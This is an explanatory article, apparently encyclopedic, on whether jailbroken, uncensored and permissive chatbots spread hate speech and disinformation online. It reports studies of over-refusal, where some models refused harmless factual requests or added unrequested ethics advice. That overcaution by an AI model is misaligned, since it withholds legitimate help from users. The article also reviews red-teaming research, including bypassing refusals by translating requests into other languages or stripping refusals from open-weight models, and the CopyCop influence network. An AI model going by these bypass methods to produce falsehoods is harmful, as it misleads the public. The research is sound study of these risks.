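# Hateful and False Web Content from Jailbroken Chatbots

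## The concern and where it came from

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use a language model, a neural network that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Because these models can draft racist pamphlets and invented news reports as well as cover letters, developers train their chatbots to refuse requests for hateful or false content. The refusals are imperfect, and since 2023 researchers and journalists have worried that people who get around them will fill the web with hate speech, abuse and disinformation.

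### How a chatbot learns to refuse

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 contributors, describes how developers build such a system in stages. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet, and it learns the patterns of the language and a broad stock of information. Developers filter this data to reduce harmful material, but some of the abuse and falsehood that people write online gets through. The resulting base model has not been specifically trained to refuse requests.

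Developers later train the model to refuse certain requests, in a stage called post-training. They show it further examples of the behaviour they want (supervised fine-tuning), or they reward outputs that people prefer and penalise outputs that people dislike (reinforcement learning from human feedback). This makes refusals more likely, but no written rule inside the model forbids a topic. The company may also add separate filters that block harmful inputs and outputs. Journalists usually call the training and filters together "guardrails".

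A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. A user can type one in without breaking into the company's computers. If the company runs the model on its own machines, it can watch for jailbreaks, block the ones it knows and close the accounts of people who use them.

A company loses that control with an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download, run and alter. The company's filters are not part of the model, so they are not included in the download. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, nobody can contain such a model after its release, and others can retrain it to get past its built-in safeguards. The result is an uncensored model, which no longer refuses requests and so needs no jailbreak. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of how these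 models circulate, calls redistribution a "persistence layer". The original developer cannot recall a model as long as people keep passing on copies. Press accounts of "jailbroken chatbots" tend to omit uncensored models, although these models are a simpler way to produce hateful text in bulk and propagandists already use them.

### Hateful, abusive, false

Four terms describe the text itself, and writers often conflate them. Hate speech is text that attacks or dehumanises people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or an ethnicity. Toxicity is broader and covers rude, abusive or threatening language of any kind. Researchers usually score it with an automatic classifier. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever its author believed. Disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. *Facing reality?* (2022), a report by the European Union's police agency,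 Europol, on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video and audio made with AI), applies the same test of intent.

Each of these needs its own count, because a method that finds one will miss another. A toxicity classifier reacts to wording, so it will flag a foul-mouthed quarrel about football and miss a calm article claiming that a vaccine contains poison. A fact-checker would catch the article but would find nothing to check in a bare slur. The text does not show intent, so an investigator has to find out who made a page and why before calling it disinformation.

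The categories also overlap, so adding them up counts some items twice. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2025) collected fact-checkers' examples of AI videos that feed anti-immigration and Islamophobic narratives. In one, young people criticise German migration policy. The video is synthetic, so it deceives anyone who takes the speakers for real. Whether it is also hateful depends on what they say, since criticising a policy is not in itself an attack on a group. A single tally of "harmful AI content" would hide that difference, which also affects the choice of remedy, because a correction can answer a false claim but does little about contempt.

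### The fear before and after July 2023

The concern predates these chatbots. In February 2021 Nina Schick, who had published a book on deepfakes the year before, predicted in an interview that AI-made media would "pollute an already corrupt and broken information ecosystem" (Schaefer, 2021, *The hope and peril of synthetic content*). Schick was thinking mainly of video. On a podcast two months later, Schick granted that GPT-3, the leading text model at the time, could become a powerful tool of persuasion, but considered video the greater concern because people watch more than they read (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*).

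*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) examined the use of language models in influence operations, which are coordinated campaigns that hide who is behind them in order to sway opinion. The paper was a collaboration between researchers from Georgetown University, Stanford and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It drew on a workshop they had held in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

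Jailbreaks became part of the concern in July 2023, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a paper showing that software could automatically bypass the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. Ordinary users had been doing this by hand for months with cleverly worded requests, but the automation and the number of chatbots affected were new.

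Press coverage quickly moved from the chatbots to the web. Metz (2023), reporting for the *New York Times*, wrote that the research underscored a growing concern that chatbots could "flood the internet with false and dangerous information". TechTarget's *Researchers bust ChatGPT guardrails, question gen AI safety* reported that the researchers had tricked the models into producing "a nearly unlimited amount of disinformation, hate speech and other harmful content". Both descriptions are fair as statements of what the chatbots could now produce, but neither article named a web page where such text had appeared or a reader who had come across it.

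The experts Metz quoted spoke mostly about the safeguards. Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the paper, saw "no obvious solution", and Aviv Ovadya of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who had helped OpenAI test its technology, spoke of the "brittleness" of the defences. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which had received the findings a few days earlier, said they were working on stronger defences. The researchers expected that the companies could block the particular jailbreaks in the paper, but they knew of no way to stop all attacks of that kind.

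The flood of toxic web text that headlines emphasized was a secondary theme of the research, even though the research became the best-known argument for worrying about it. Matt Fredrikson, another of the researchers, did tell Metz that people could use chatbots to talk others into believing disinformation. But in Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, he judged that the direct harms from toxic chatbot text "may not be especially severe" for the time being, and worried more about attackers hijacking AI systems that act without human supervision. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* led with a third danger, hazardous information such as instructions for making a pandemic pathogen. TechTarget's examples, which included building a bomb and stealing someone's identity, also fit this category. Such instructions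 do harm when the person who asked for them uses them, and posting them online makes little difference to that harm.

### The 90 per cent forecast

People still cite Europol for a forecast that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Europol's wording in 2022 was more cautious. It wrote that experts estimated that "as much as" 90% of online content "may" be synthetic by 2026. Europol did not measure or model anything to arrive at this figure. Its footnote cites only Schick's 2020 book, *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*.

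The magazine Reason checked the footnote after seeing the figure in the *New York Times*. Its article *That Time We Tried To Make Sense of a Statistic* traces the passage in the book to a conversation with Victor Riparbelli, the chief executive of Synthesia, a London company that sells AI-generated video to businesses. Riparbelli thought that synthetic video might make up as much as 90% of all video content in as little as three to five years. The "experts" were therefore one person with a commercial interest in the answer, and his estimate covered video, not the written text that a jailbroken chatbot produces.

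The forecast kept changing as people repeated it. Schick gave a later date on the podcast in 2021. Harrison, in *Experts*, quoted Europol's sentence correctly, but under a headline that changed "may" to "will". Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* also omitted the qualifiers, though it was otherwise sceptical about the flood. Riparbelli (2025), who originated the prediction, recalled it in *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon* as bolder than it was in the book.

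| Where the forecast appears | Share | Of what | By when | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schick's book, 2020 | up to 90%, "may" | all video content | three to five years | Riparbelli |
| Schick's podcast interview with Wiblin and Harris, 2021 | up to 90% | audiovisual content online | end of the decade | "some experts" |
| Europol, 2022 | as much as 90%, "may" | online content | 2026 | "experts" |
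| Headline over the article by Harrison | 90%, "will" | online content | 2026 | "experts" |
| Axios | 90%, "would" | online content | 2026 | Europol |
| Riparbelli, 2025 | 95% | internet content | 2025 | himself |

Reason pointed out that a forecast of "up to" 90% comes true at any value between 0 and 90, which makes it hard to refute and uninformative. The version without "up to" is wrong, since measured shares are far lower (about half of newly published articles in the count that Axios reported). Riparbelli conceded in 2025 that the current share is hard to measure, but he still expected it to come close to the prediction within a few years.

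Even if the forecast had been correct, readers could have learned little from it about hate or lies. Right after the famous line, Europol added that people make most synthetic media for gaming, to improve services or to improve the quality of life. An AI-written product description adds to the machine-made share of the web, and no chatbot would refuse to write it. Combining the forecast, which was about volume, with the 2023 demonstration, which was about refusals, could suggest to a reader that the web will fill with machine-written hate, but neither was a prediction of that.

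### Five links

The argument that jailbroken chatbots harm the public has several steps, and any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

1. A language model can produce the hateful or false text.
2. Someone publishes it.
3. People see it.
4. It changes what they believe or do.
5. It re-enters AI systems, which learn from it or repeat it to their own users.

In July 2023, researchers tested the first link by sending requests to chatbots and recording the answers. The experiment involved no publishers or audience, and its result would have been the same however much jailbroken text was on the web. The result is therefore not evidence of whether the web held any such text, or of whether links three, four and five hold.

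Proof that safeguards fail is bad news for the later links only if a shortage of text was holding propagandists and bigots back, and the demonstration does not support that premise. Schick, hardly a sceptic about the technology, argued in the 2021 podcast that older forms of political disinformation already worked so well that "There's no need to make a deepfake right now." Reason made a similar point about rumours, which can take off from a mislabelled photograph or a misquoted speech. However, cheaper text may tempt people who could never have paid writers, and one of the threat reports that Bengio and colleagues quote describes generative AI as a low-cost way for hostile actors to increase the scale of their operations. Working out which effect is larger requires evidence about publishers and their budgets, which more tests of chatbots will not provide.

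Even ten thousand published pages may go unread if no search engine ranks them and no one shares them. Evidence for the third and fourth links therefore has to come from traffic data, from what platforms show their users, and from studies of what people believe before and after they read. According to a summary of the 2026 safety report on Inside Privacy, a legal blog, AI-generated content measurably shifts people's beliefs in experiments, but there is still little evidence that it manipulates people at scale. Bengio and colleagues want more research under realistic conditions, including on social media platforms and other systems that distribute content. An essay in The New Atlantis goes further and describes a "critical disconnect" between what is possible in the laboratory and what happens in the field, with the early alarm over deepfakes as its main example.

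The same essay concedes that the public knows little about how much governments use generated text in influence operations, and that most of what it knows comes from irregular investigations and leaks. This lack of evidence weakens both the sceptical case and the alarmed one. People who run covert campaigns try not to be noticed, so a low count of discovered operations could mean either that the problem is small or that detection is poor.

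The fifth link can happen without the third and fourth. Companies that train language models collect text in bulk from the open web, meaning pages anyone can reach without logging in. Many draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. Crawlers copy a page whether or not anyone has visited it, and some chatbots also search the web while composing an answer. A propaganda site with almost no visitors would therefore fail at the third link but could still reach people through a chatbot that had picked up its claims.

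## How chatbots come to write hateful or false text

The July 2023 demonstration made jailbreaks famous, but a person who wants a racist post or an invented news story from a language model has three other ways to get one. A guarded chatbot may produce it on request, without a jailbreak. They can also run an uncensored model on their own computer, or use a chatbot whose operator chose to make it permissive. The resulting text may look much the same in every case, but who had a chance to stop it depends on the method.

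| Route | What the user needs | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a guarded chatbot | Access to the chatbot and a jailbreak that still works | The company, by blocking the jailbreak or closing the account |
| Plain request that a guarded chatbot fulfils | Access to the chatbot | The company, if it can recognise the purpose behind an ordinary-looking request |
| Uncensored open-weight model | A free download and a computer to run it on | Nobody, once copies circulate, though sites that host the files can make them harder to find |
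| Permissive chatbot | A web browser | The operator, who chose the behaviour, or the firms that supply its model and hosting |

### Getting round a refusal

Users jailbreak a chatbot by wording a request so that the model does not treat it as one it should decline. Few people have to invent a jailbreak, since users share them on Reddit and Discord, as *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs* (Hussain, Zhao and Vincent, 2025) notes. Companies can read those forums too, and the same paper found that several jailbreaks from earlier studies had largely stopped working on ChatGPT. Jailbreakers therefore keep needing new ones, and the company can log every attempt they send.

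An uncensored model spares the user both problems. *Sword and Shield* (Lim, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the spread of such models as a reason misuse persists even as the large providers keep reinforcing their safeguards. The user needs some technical confidence and a suitable computer, though an ordinary personal computer can run the smaller models. The Russian propaganda network CopyCop uses uncensored models.

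Getting hateful or false text from a permissive chatbot takes no technical skill. In *Uncensored AI*, Thomas and Schumann (2026) examined a chatbot of the same name for the broadcaster Euronews. Two entrepreneurs founded it in Omaha, Nebraska, in 2023, and its selling point is "unfiltered information". An operator can retrain a model to be permissive or instruct an ordinary one to be, and the chatbot's name does not show which method was used. When the journalists asked whether the Holocaust was real, the chatbot answered that it was a lie. It called the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory in which elites deliberately replace Europe's population with migrants, a "documented policy". Thomas and Schumann report that it produced conspiracy theories most of the time, although the same question sometimes got a more careful answer. They give no counts, so the article shows that such text is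 easy to get from this chatbot but does not establish a rate.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of information sources, found US influencers posting screenshots of the chatbot's answers on X, where they had 3.4 million followers between them. One screenshot contained the claim that Israeli intelligence was responsible for the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, for which there is no evidence. Posting such screenshots is a crude trick but probably an effective one, because influencers can present a claim as something a machine worked out.

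The operator is the obvious one to stop this, but here the operator is selling the behaviour. Larger companies can end up in a similar position, as xAI did when its chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025. An operator can also relax a chatbot's limits selectively. Euronews' fact-checkers had earlier tested Alice, the Russian company Yandex's chatbot, and found that it mostly gave answers in line with the Kremlin's position when asked in Russian but refused to answer questions in English.

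### Asking plainly

Chatbots comply with many undisguised requests for false text. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The team, most of whom worked at the Alan Turing Institute in London, wrote DisElect, a collection of 2,200 requests that someone running a campaign to mislead British voters might make.

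Half of the requests were for false information about voting in 50 towns, for example that the election date had moved or that a library card was valid identification. The other half were for claims about 50 members of parliament, for example that one was under investigation for colluding with China. For each imaginary campaign, the model had to write, in four stages, the opening of a news article, a biography for a fake Twitter account, a post complaining about the news, and a reply agreeing with the post. The posts and replies had to come from a left-wing or right-wing character.

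The researchers sent the requests, without jailbreaks, to 13 models released between February 2019 (GPT-2) and April 2024 (Llama 3). Another model sorted the answers into four classes: compliance, refusal, incoherent text, and "soft refusal", an answer that neither declines nor does what the user wanted. On 100 answers that the researchers had labelled by hand, this model was 96% accurate for refusals and 86% for the other classes.

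The 13 models together refused 6.8% of the voting requests and 12.4% of the requests about MPs. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than a tenth of either set. Soft refusals were more common, at 21.4% of the voting requests and 17.5% of those about MPs, but they are poor evidence of caution. The five oldest models produced 83.5% of the soft refusals and incoherent answers, probably because they were bad at following instructions of any kind.

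Williams and colleagues also asked 50 harmless questions about elections to test whether the models that refused malicious requests could distinguish them from harmless ones. Llama 2 and Gemma refused some of these questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro, which also refused malicious requests, answered the harmless questions, so the paper's abstract is too sweeping in stating that the models which refused malicious requests also refused benign ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral refused none of the 2,200 malicious requests but did refuse a harmless one, on the grounds that they lacked up-to-date information.

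All three cautious models were much more likely to refuse when the character was right-wing. They also refused more often when the target was a female MP rather than a male one, or a Labour MP rather than a Conservative. This pattern is probably unintended, and the researchers suggest that it comes from differences in the training data or safety training.

It would be easy to read these figures as a scandal, and I think partly a mistake.

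Two hundred of the 2,200 requests asked only for the biography of a left-wing or right-wing resident of some town, which novelists also ask for. A post complaining about a new voting date does harm only because the date is invented, and a model with no access to the news may be unable to tell. Williams and colleagues doubt that refusals alone can stop this kind of campaign, because so much of the text it uses looks harmless. They do not claim that models should refuse every request in their collection.

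### Newer models

The 13 models are now outdated. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test on 17 models in July 2026. (Jonathan Bright worked on both studies.) They drew their claims from a system that monitors outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. They kept claims that would do serious harm if widely believed, and scored only those that an automated fact-check had not found to be true. They asked each model for text promoting the claim in four ways, ranging from a bare request for a social media post to a prompt that cast the model as a news influencer or an advocacy campaigner. They counted a model as complying if it repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse.

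Compliance ranged from 9.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 90.7% for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral. The researchers repeated the exercise with 50 harmless political facts and 50 well-founded criticisms of China. Rounded results for some of the models are below.

| Model | State-media claims (%) | Harmless facts (%) | Facts critical of China (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 70 | 55 |
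| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 70 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 25 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 95 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63 | 98 | 90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 91 | 86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67 | 96 | 18 |
| Ministral 14B | 91 | 96 | 98 |

The second column of figures makes the cautious models' results in the first look less impressive. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell short on nearly a third of the harmless facts, often because it added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, both Chinese, refused to write well-documented statements about Taiwan or the Tiananmen Square killings, so some of their apparent caution is censorship. Kimi's company filter blocked 55 of the 200 requests before the model could answer.

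A compliance rate also doesn't show how much more or less harmful a model makes the claim. The three Ministral models added invented details in more than 60% of their answers. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time but never added invented details, and in about a third of cases it removed most of the harm from the claim.

Model size did not explain the differences, which followed the developer more closely. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models to write arguments containing deliberate fallacies and found a similar split, with two models refusing most requests and the other two refusing almost none. Compliance rates can also change between versions of a developer's model. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13.2% of the state-media requests, compared with about 3% for its predecessor.

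The average compliance rate hardly matters to anyone planning a campaign, because they need only one model that writes what they want, and in July 2026 many would. Of the four versions of the request, the bare one had the highest compliance, so the elaborate framings didn't help. All the requests were in English, so the results probably understate the problem in other languages.

### Who the lie is about

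Evidence supports that last suspicion. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) collected claims that fact-checkers had debunked in eight regions, turned them into 440 requests for articles, and translated each request into eight languages. They also replaced the country, politician or group in each claim with a blank, so that they could ask a model for the same lie about almost any place. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, date from 2024 and 2025.

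Native speakers read the first set of answers and marked whether the model had written the article. Changing only the language of the request had a large effect on compliance. Llama 3.3 complied with 69% of the requests from Nigeria in English, 88% in Urdu and all of them in Nepali. On the claims from Cameroon, GPT-4o's compliance rose from 77% in English to 100% in Urdu. A user who is refused in English may therefore get the article by translating the request.

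The researchers then filled in the blanks for 195 countries and asked Llama 3.3 to write the articles, and this time a model judged whether it had complied. In English, it complied with about 66% of the requests about the United States or Britain, and with 82% or 83% of those about Yemen, São Tomé and Príncipe and Eswatini. Compliance tended to fall as a country's score on the United Nations' Human Development Index rose, though the correlation was modest (−0.35). The correlation was stronger in French and not statistically significant in Nepali, Farsi or Urdu. One plausible explanation is that a model trained on little text about Eswatini has less information to contradict a false story set there. The researchers chose the index partly as a stand-in for how much a country appears in training data.

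Success rates by type of target are more relevant to hate speech. Averaged over all countries, the English requests succeeded 41% of the time when the lie was about a named public figure and 58% when it was about a politician. The rate was 86% for lies about a nationality and 88% for lies about a religious group, such as a story that its leaders were selling women as slaves. Only 19 of the templates concerned religious groups, so the last figure is based on little data. The results still suggest that the models protected individuals from lies better than they protected national and religious groups, which is worrying if the aim is to prevent incitement. The gap was smaller in most of the other languages.

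Khan and colleagues ran the requests through three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's separate safety filter for screening what users type, and each missed most of them. The first two flagged about 4% and 6% of the English requests. The third, to which Meta had added a category for defamation, flagged 43% of the English requests but only 9% of those in Igbo, a Nigerian language. Having a model search the web for evidence before writing sharply reduced the number of false articles, but the model also turned down many true stories because it could not always find a page that confirmed them.

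### Whether the text passes as human

A model that complies is of little use to a covert campaign if readers immediately recognise its text as AI-written. Between March and June 2024, in the second part of the DisElect study, Williams and colleagues tested whether 2,340 people in Britain could tell AI text from human writing. Each participant saw one model's output mixed with an equal number of human-written items and labelled every item as human or AI. The study ran three experiments with 780 people each. Two used accusations against an MP, one in a left-wing voice and the other in a right-wing voice, and the third used a false claim that the date of local elections in London had changed.

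For nine of the 13 models, participants judged more than half of the text to be human-written. Llama 3 had the highest rate at 62%, followed by Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%. On average, participants judged text from both models to be human more often than text that people had written. However, another research team had made up the human text for the purpose, and experienced propagandists might have written more convincing text. Participants also seem to have assumed that about half the items were AI-generated, so the more machine text they accepted as human, the more human text they rejected.

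Local material was harder to pass off as human-written. The average score fell from 53% for the left-wing accusations to 44% for the London date change, where neither of the two best models outscored the human writers. Llama 2 and Gemma scored lower because some of their items were refusals, which anyone can recognise as a chatbot's. Mistral and Phi-2, which are small enough to run on a personal computer, scored about as well as GPT-4. Persuasion experiments address the separate question of whether readers believe text that they take for human.

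Machine-written text was much easier for software to distinguish from human writing in the one comparison that used jailbroken models. Hussain and colleagues compared false medical text from three such models with 791 Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Both used fake sources to sound credible, but the models tended to build structured arguments, while people on Reddit more often told stories about themselves. Simple classifiers that count words and short phrases told the two apart with 99.0% accuracy. The same kinds of classifier were only 86.5% accurate at separating false Reddit posts from true ones, so they were better at recognising the models' style than at recognising falsehood.

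The classifier would probably score lower than 99.0% outside the study. The jailbroken models wrote about only three subjects (colloidal silver, a supposed link between Covid vaccines and mpox, and the claim that the pandemic was a hoax), while the Reddit posts covered health in general, so a classifier could have scored well by learning to recognize the subjects. A campaign could also try to evade detection by asking its model for rambling personal anecdotes.

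Hussain and colleagues also tested a language model, Gemini, as a fact-checker. Its labels for whether a post contained misinformation matched those of human annotators on 191 of 200 Reddit posts. When it wrongly flagged a post, it had usually classified sarcasm or a person's account of their own treatment as a medical claim.

### What people ask chatbots for

All these experiments measure what models will do when a researcher asks. Logs of real conversations give some idea of what the public asks for. *WildChat* (2024) is a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, whose users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. OpenAI's moderation classifier, a program that flags harmful text, marked some of the users' messages as toxic, and 88.51% of those were sexual. About one flagged message in nine was therefore flagged only for other reasons, such as hate,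 harassment, violence or self-harm. A message can fall into several categories, so some of the sexual ones may be hateful too.

The logs cannot provide a comparable figure for disinformation because the classifier has no category for it. The classifier also misses some sexual and violent requests that it is meant to flag. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), which describes another million conversations, includes examples.

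Neither collection represents ordinary users. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a few very heavy users dominate WildChat. The LMSYS conversations come from sites where people try out and compare models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a reanalysis of 777,453 of them, found a concentration of explicit and adversarial requests. The most important bias here is that WildChat leaves out covert campaigns, because its users agreed twice to the publication of their chats and nobody running such a campaign would do that. The logs are therefore decent evidence that casual users who test a chatbot's limits mostly want erotica, but very weak evidence about propagandists.

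### The price of a million posts

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies charge by the token. A short social media post is about 50 tokens, so a million posts are about 50 million tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, they would cost $50. Prices vary by model, but even at ten times that price they would cost $500. Even if the model complied only one time in eleven, and the operator paid for each failed attempt as if it were a full post, a million posts would cost $550 at the $1 price.

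The usual comparison is with the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 US election. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that it had a team of 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height. At that pace, a million items would have taken 19 years. But this is only about two and a half items per person per week. Writing a tweet takes far less time than that, so either the count covers only part of what the staff produced, or they spent most of their time on something other than writing. The items also included memes, Facebook groups and whole fake personas, which the $50 does not buy.

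Williams and colleagues compared costs more carefully for news articles. A Chinese content service charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words, so ten a day would cost $4,500 a month. The same number of articles cost 30 cents with Gemini and $9 with Llama 3 on a rented machine. Either model would save more than 99 percent, or about $54,000 a year. That is a small sum for a state such as Russia, which could already afford ten articles a day. Quelle and colleagues mention leaked documents that put the annual budget of its digital influence operations at hundreds of millions of dollars. The lower price mainly helps those who had no budget, such as a lone extremist or a small firm that sells fake engagement, and states that want far more text or text in many languages.

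Generative AI has made text almost free to produce, but while posting it is also free, little else about distribution is. Lim and colleagues quote a stronger claim from Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, that social media had already made distribution free and that "generative AI takes the cost of generation to zero". The Internet Research Agency had to make the 470 pages, accounts and groups it used look like the work of unconnected Americans. A model can write a fake account's biography in a second, but someone still has to register the account, hide who controls it and replace it when the platform takes it down. Websites need domains, hosting and an owner who cannot be traced.

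Someone also has to choose claims that suit the audience, get the local details right and remove the occasional refusal before the text goes out under a fake name. Models may take over part of this editorial work. Lim and colleagues had 25 people play a game on an imitation web forum, in which one player in each group of five secretly spread disinformation. They found that players used their chatbots for advice on strategy as well as for writing. With only five groups, the game shows that chatbots can be used this way but gives little evidence of how well the advice works.

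The largest remaining obstacle is finding an audience. Gaining followers takes time, money for advertising or help from someone who already has followers. Uncensored AI had that help from influencers who shared its answers.

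## Propaganda sites and fake accounts that publish generated text

The website DC Weekly shows what changes when a propagandist starts using a language model. It posed as an American news outlet until December 2023, when the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. Its reporters were fictional and its design was an off-the-shelf template. The site mixed news taken from real outlets with more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

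*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly's output before and after the site adopted AI. The researchers had identified the operation before it became public, and they saved nearly all of the site's posts while it was still running. Their analysis covers the 22,889 articles the site published from April to November 2023, or about 94 a day.

### The day the copying stopped

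Until 20 September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles word for word from other outlets, mostly The Gateway Pundit, a strongly partisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. The operators changed little except the original outlet's name, which they replaced with their own. From that day on, searches for sentences from new articles found no other copies. The facts, quotations and pictures still matched a story another outlet had published the same day, so the operators were now having the stories reworded.

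One article from the first day contained a notice that it "has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model" and did not necessarily reflect the views of Fox News. Models do not reliably report their own version number, so the notice is better evidence of when the article was generated and which company supplied the model than of the exact model used.

Other articles contained notes from the model about its instructions. According to one, the article took a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. According to another, the article favoured Donald Trump and the Republicans and portrayed Joe Biden and the Democrats negatively. The operators also used the model to rate possible source stories for importance, and a Fox News report on alleged abuses at the US tax authority scored 75.

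None of the notes that Wack and colleagues quote suggests a jailbreak. The operators supplied a real article and asked for a slanted rewrite, which a chatbot would also produce for the editor of a party newsletter.

### More articles on more subjects

DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it adopted AI. The site had slowed down sharply in the two months before the switch. Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that slowdown as their baseline, which gives a more cautious figure.

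They also tested whether the site covered a wider range of subjects. They used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates each topic's share of an article. From those shares they calculated the article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero when an article sticks to one topic and highest when it is spread evenly over all 28 topics. The average rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it, an increase of 55%, though the paper calls it almost a doubling. If the logarithms are natural, the typical article went from the equivalent of 1.3 equally weighted topics to 1.6.

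The increase appeared at every setting the researchers tried, from four topics to 48. However, the measure captures how mixed each article is, not how wide a range the site covers. A newspaper that covered many subjects, each in its own article, would score zero. The change in sources is stronger evidence of a wider range. Once a model could translate and add the slant, the operators could draw on Russian-language state media and on mainstream American reports that lacked the tone they wanted.

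A separate classifier scored the articles from June and October 2023 for particular subjects. The average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October could explain much of this change, but sizeable increases in guns and crime remained when Wack and colleagues controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They could not tell whether the operators intended the change or whether it was a side effect of using a model to score the stories.

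The researchers ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults to find out whether quality had suffered. They randomly picked ten articles about the Russian invasion of Ukraine from each period and asked participants how far they agreed with an article's main claim after reading it. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site equally credible whichever period's articles they read.

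DC Weekly had stolen the older articles from professional partisan writers. In 2023, the model therefore roughly matched the professional writing it replaced. The survey did not measure how many people read the articles outside the study, because the researchers showed them to every participant.

### Why the comparison is not proof

A before-and-after study can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes made at the same time. If DC Weekly's backers had increased its budget in September 2023, and its operators had spent the money on a new editor as well as an OpenAI account, output would have jumped on the same date. The comparison would then include the editor's work in the estimated effect of the model.

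The slowdown in the preceding months could mean that the operators were reorganising the site. They also changed their sources at the time of the switch, moving to Fox News and several Russian state outlets, and a larger supply of stories can raise output however they are rewritten.

Wack and colleagues supported the 2.4-fold figure with a regression discontinuity analysis, which fits a trend to the weekly totals on each side of the date and measures the jump between them. This accounts for growth that was already under way, but it cannot separate the model's effect from that of another change on the same date. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out other internal changes. A stronger design would compare the site with a similar one, run by the same people, that had kept copying by hand. The leaked notes show that the model was doing the rewriting and helping with the selection,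 so it probably contributed to the increase.

### From one site to hundreds

DC Weekly's reported owner was John Mark Dougan, a former sheriff's deputy from Florida who fled to Russia. When the *New York Times* linked further sites to Russia in 2024, Dougan said he owned them and denied they belonged to a Russian influence operation, according to the security company Recorded Future (2024). Recorded Future calls the wider network CopyCop, and many other researchers call it Storm-1516.

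The network kept expanding after Recorded Future exposed it in a first report on 9 May 2024. Its operators registered 120 new websites between 10 and 12 May, according to the company's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). They filled these sites with articles taken from American, British and Russian outlets less than 24 hours after the originals appeared, and attributed them to more than 1,000 invented journalists.

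The network grew again in 2025. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* counts more than 300 new sites that year, including 94 aimed at the German federal election and at least 141 posing as French news outlets. A fake fact-checking organisation called Truefact published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, three languages the network had never used before. Language models make this kind of expansion easy because they remove the need for a translator for each language.

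By then the operators were probably no longer using OpenAI's models. Recorded Future concluded that they very likely ran an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on their own servers. Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, helped pay for those servers, according to the *Washington Post* and the US Treasury.

Several pieces of circumstantial evidence suggest that the model was an uncensored version of Llama. An article from February 2025 contained a leftover note that put the model's knowledge cutoff at January 2023, close to the official cutoff of March 2023 for the Llama model in question. Dougan had talked about an uncensored Llama at a round table in Moscow the month before. During a French television interview, his screen showed a script that starts software for running models locally. Recorded Future named two uncensored versions as the most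 likely candidates because they were the most popular available. This is a guess, but it matters little which of the two it was.

CopyCop runs its own uncensored model, so it needs no jailbreak and avoids the risk of a ban. It may not strictly need an uncensored model either, since DC Weekly got its slanted rewrites from OpenAI with plain instructions. At the round table, Dougan complained about bias. He said there were no very good models "to amplify Russian news" and asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to retrain one.

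Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and Recorded Future thinks this is why CopyCop's sites keep publishing their model's stray remarks. For some articles, the operators apparently failed to get the text in the format their publishing software expected.

### Filler and fabrications

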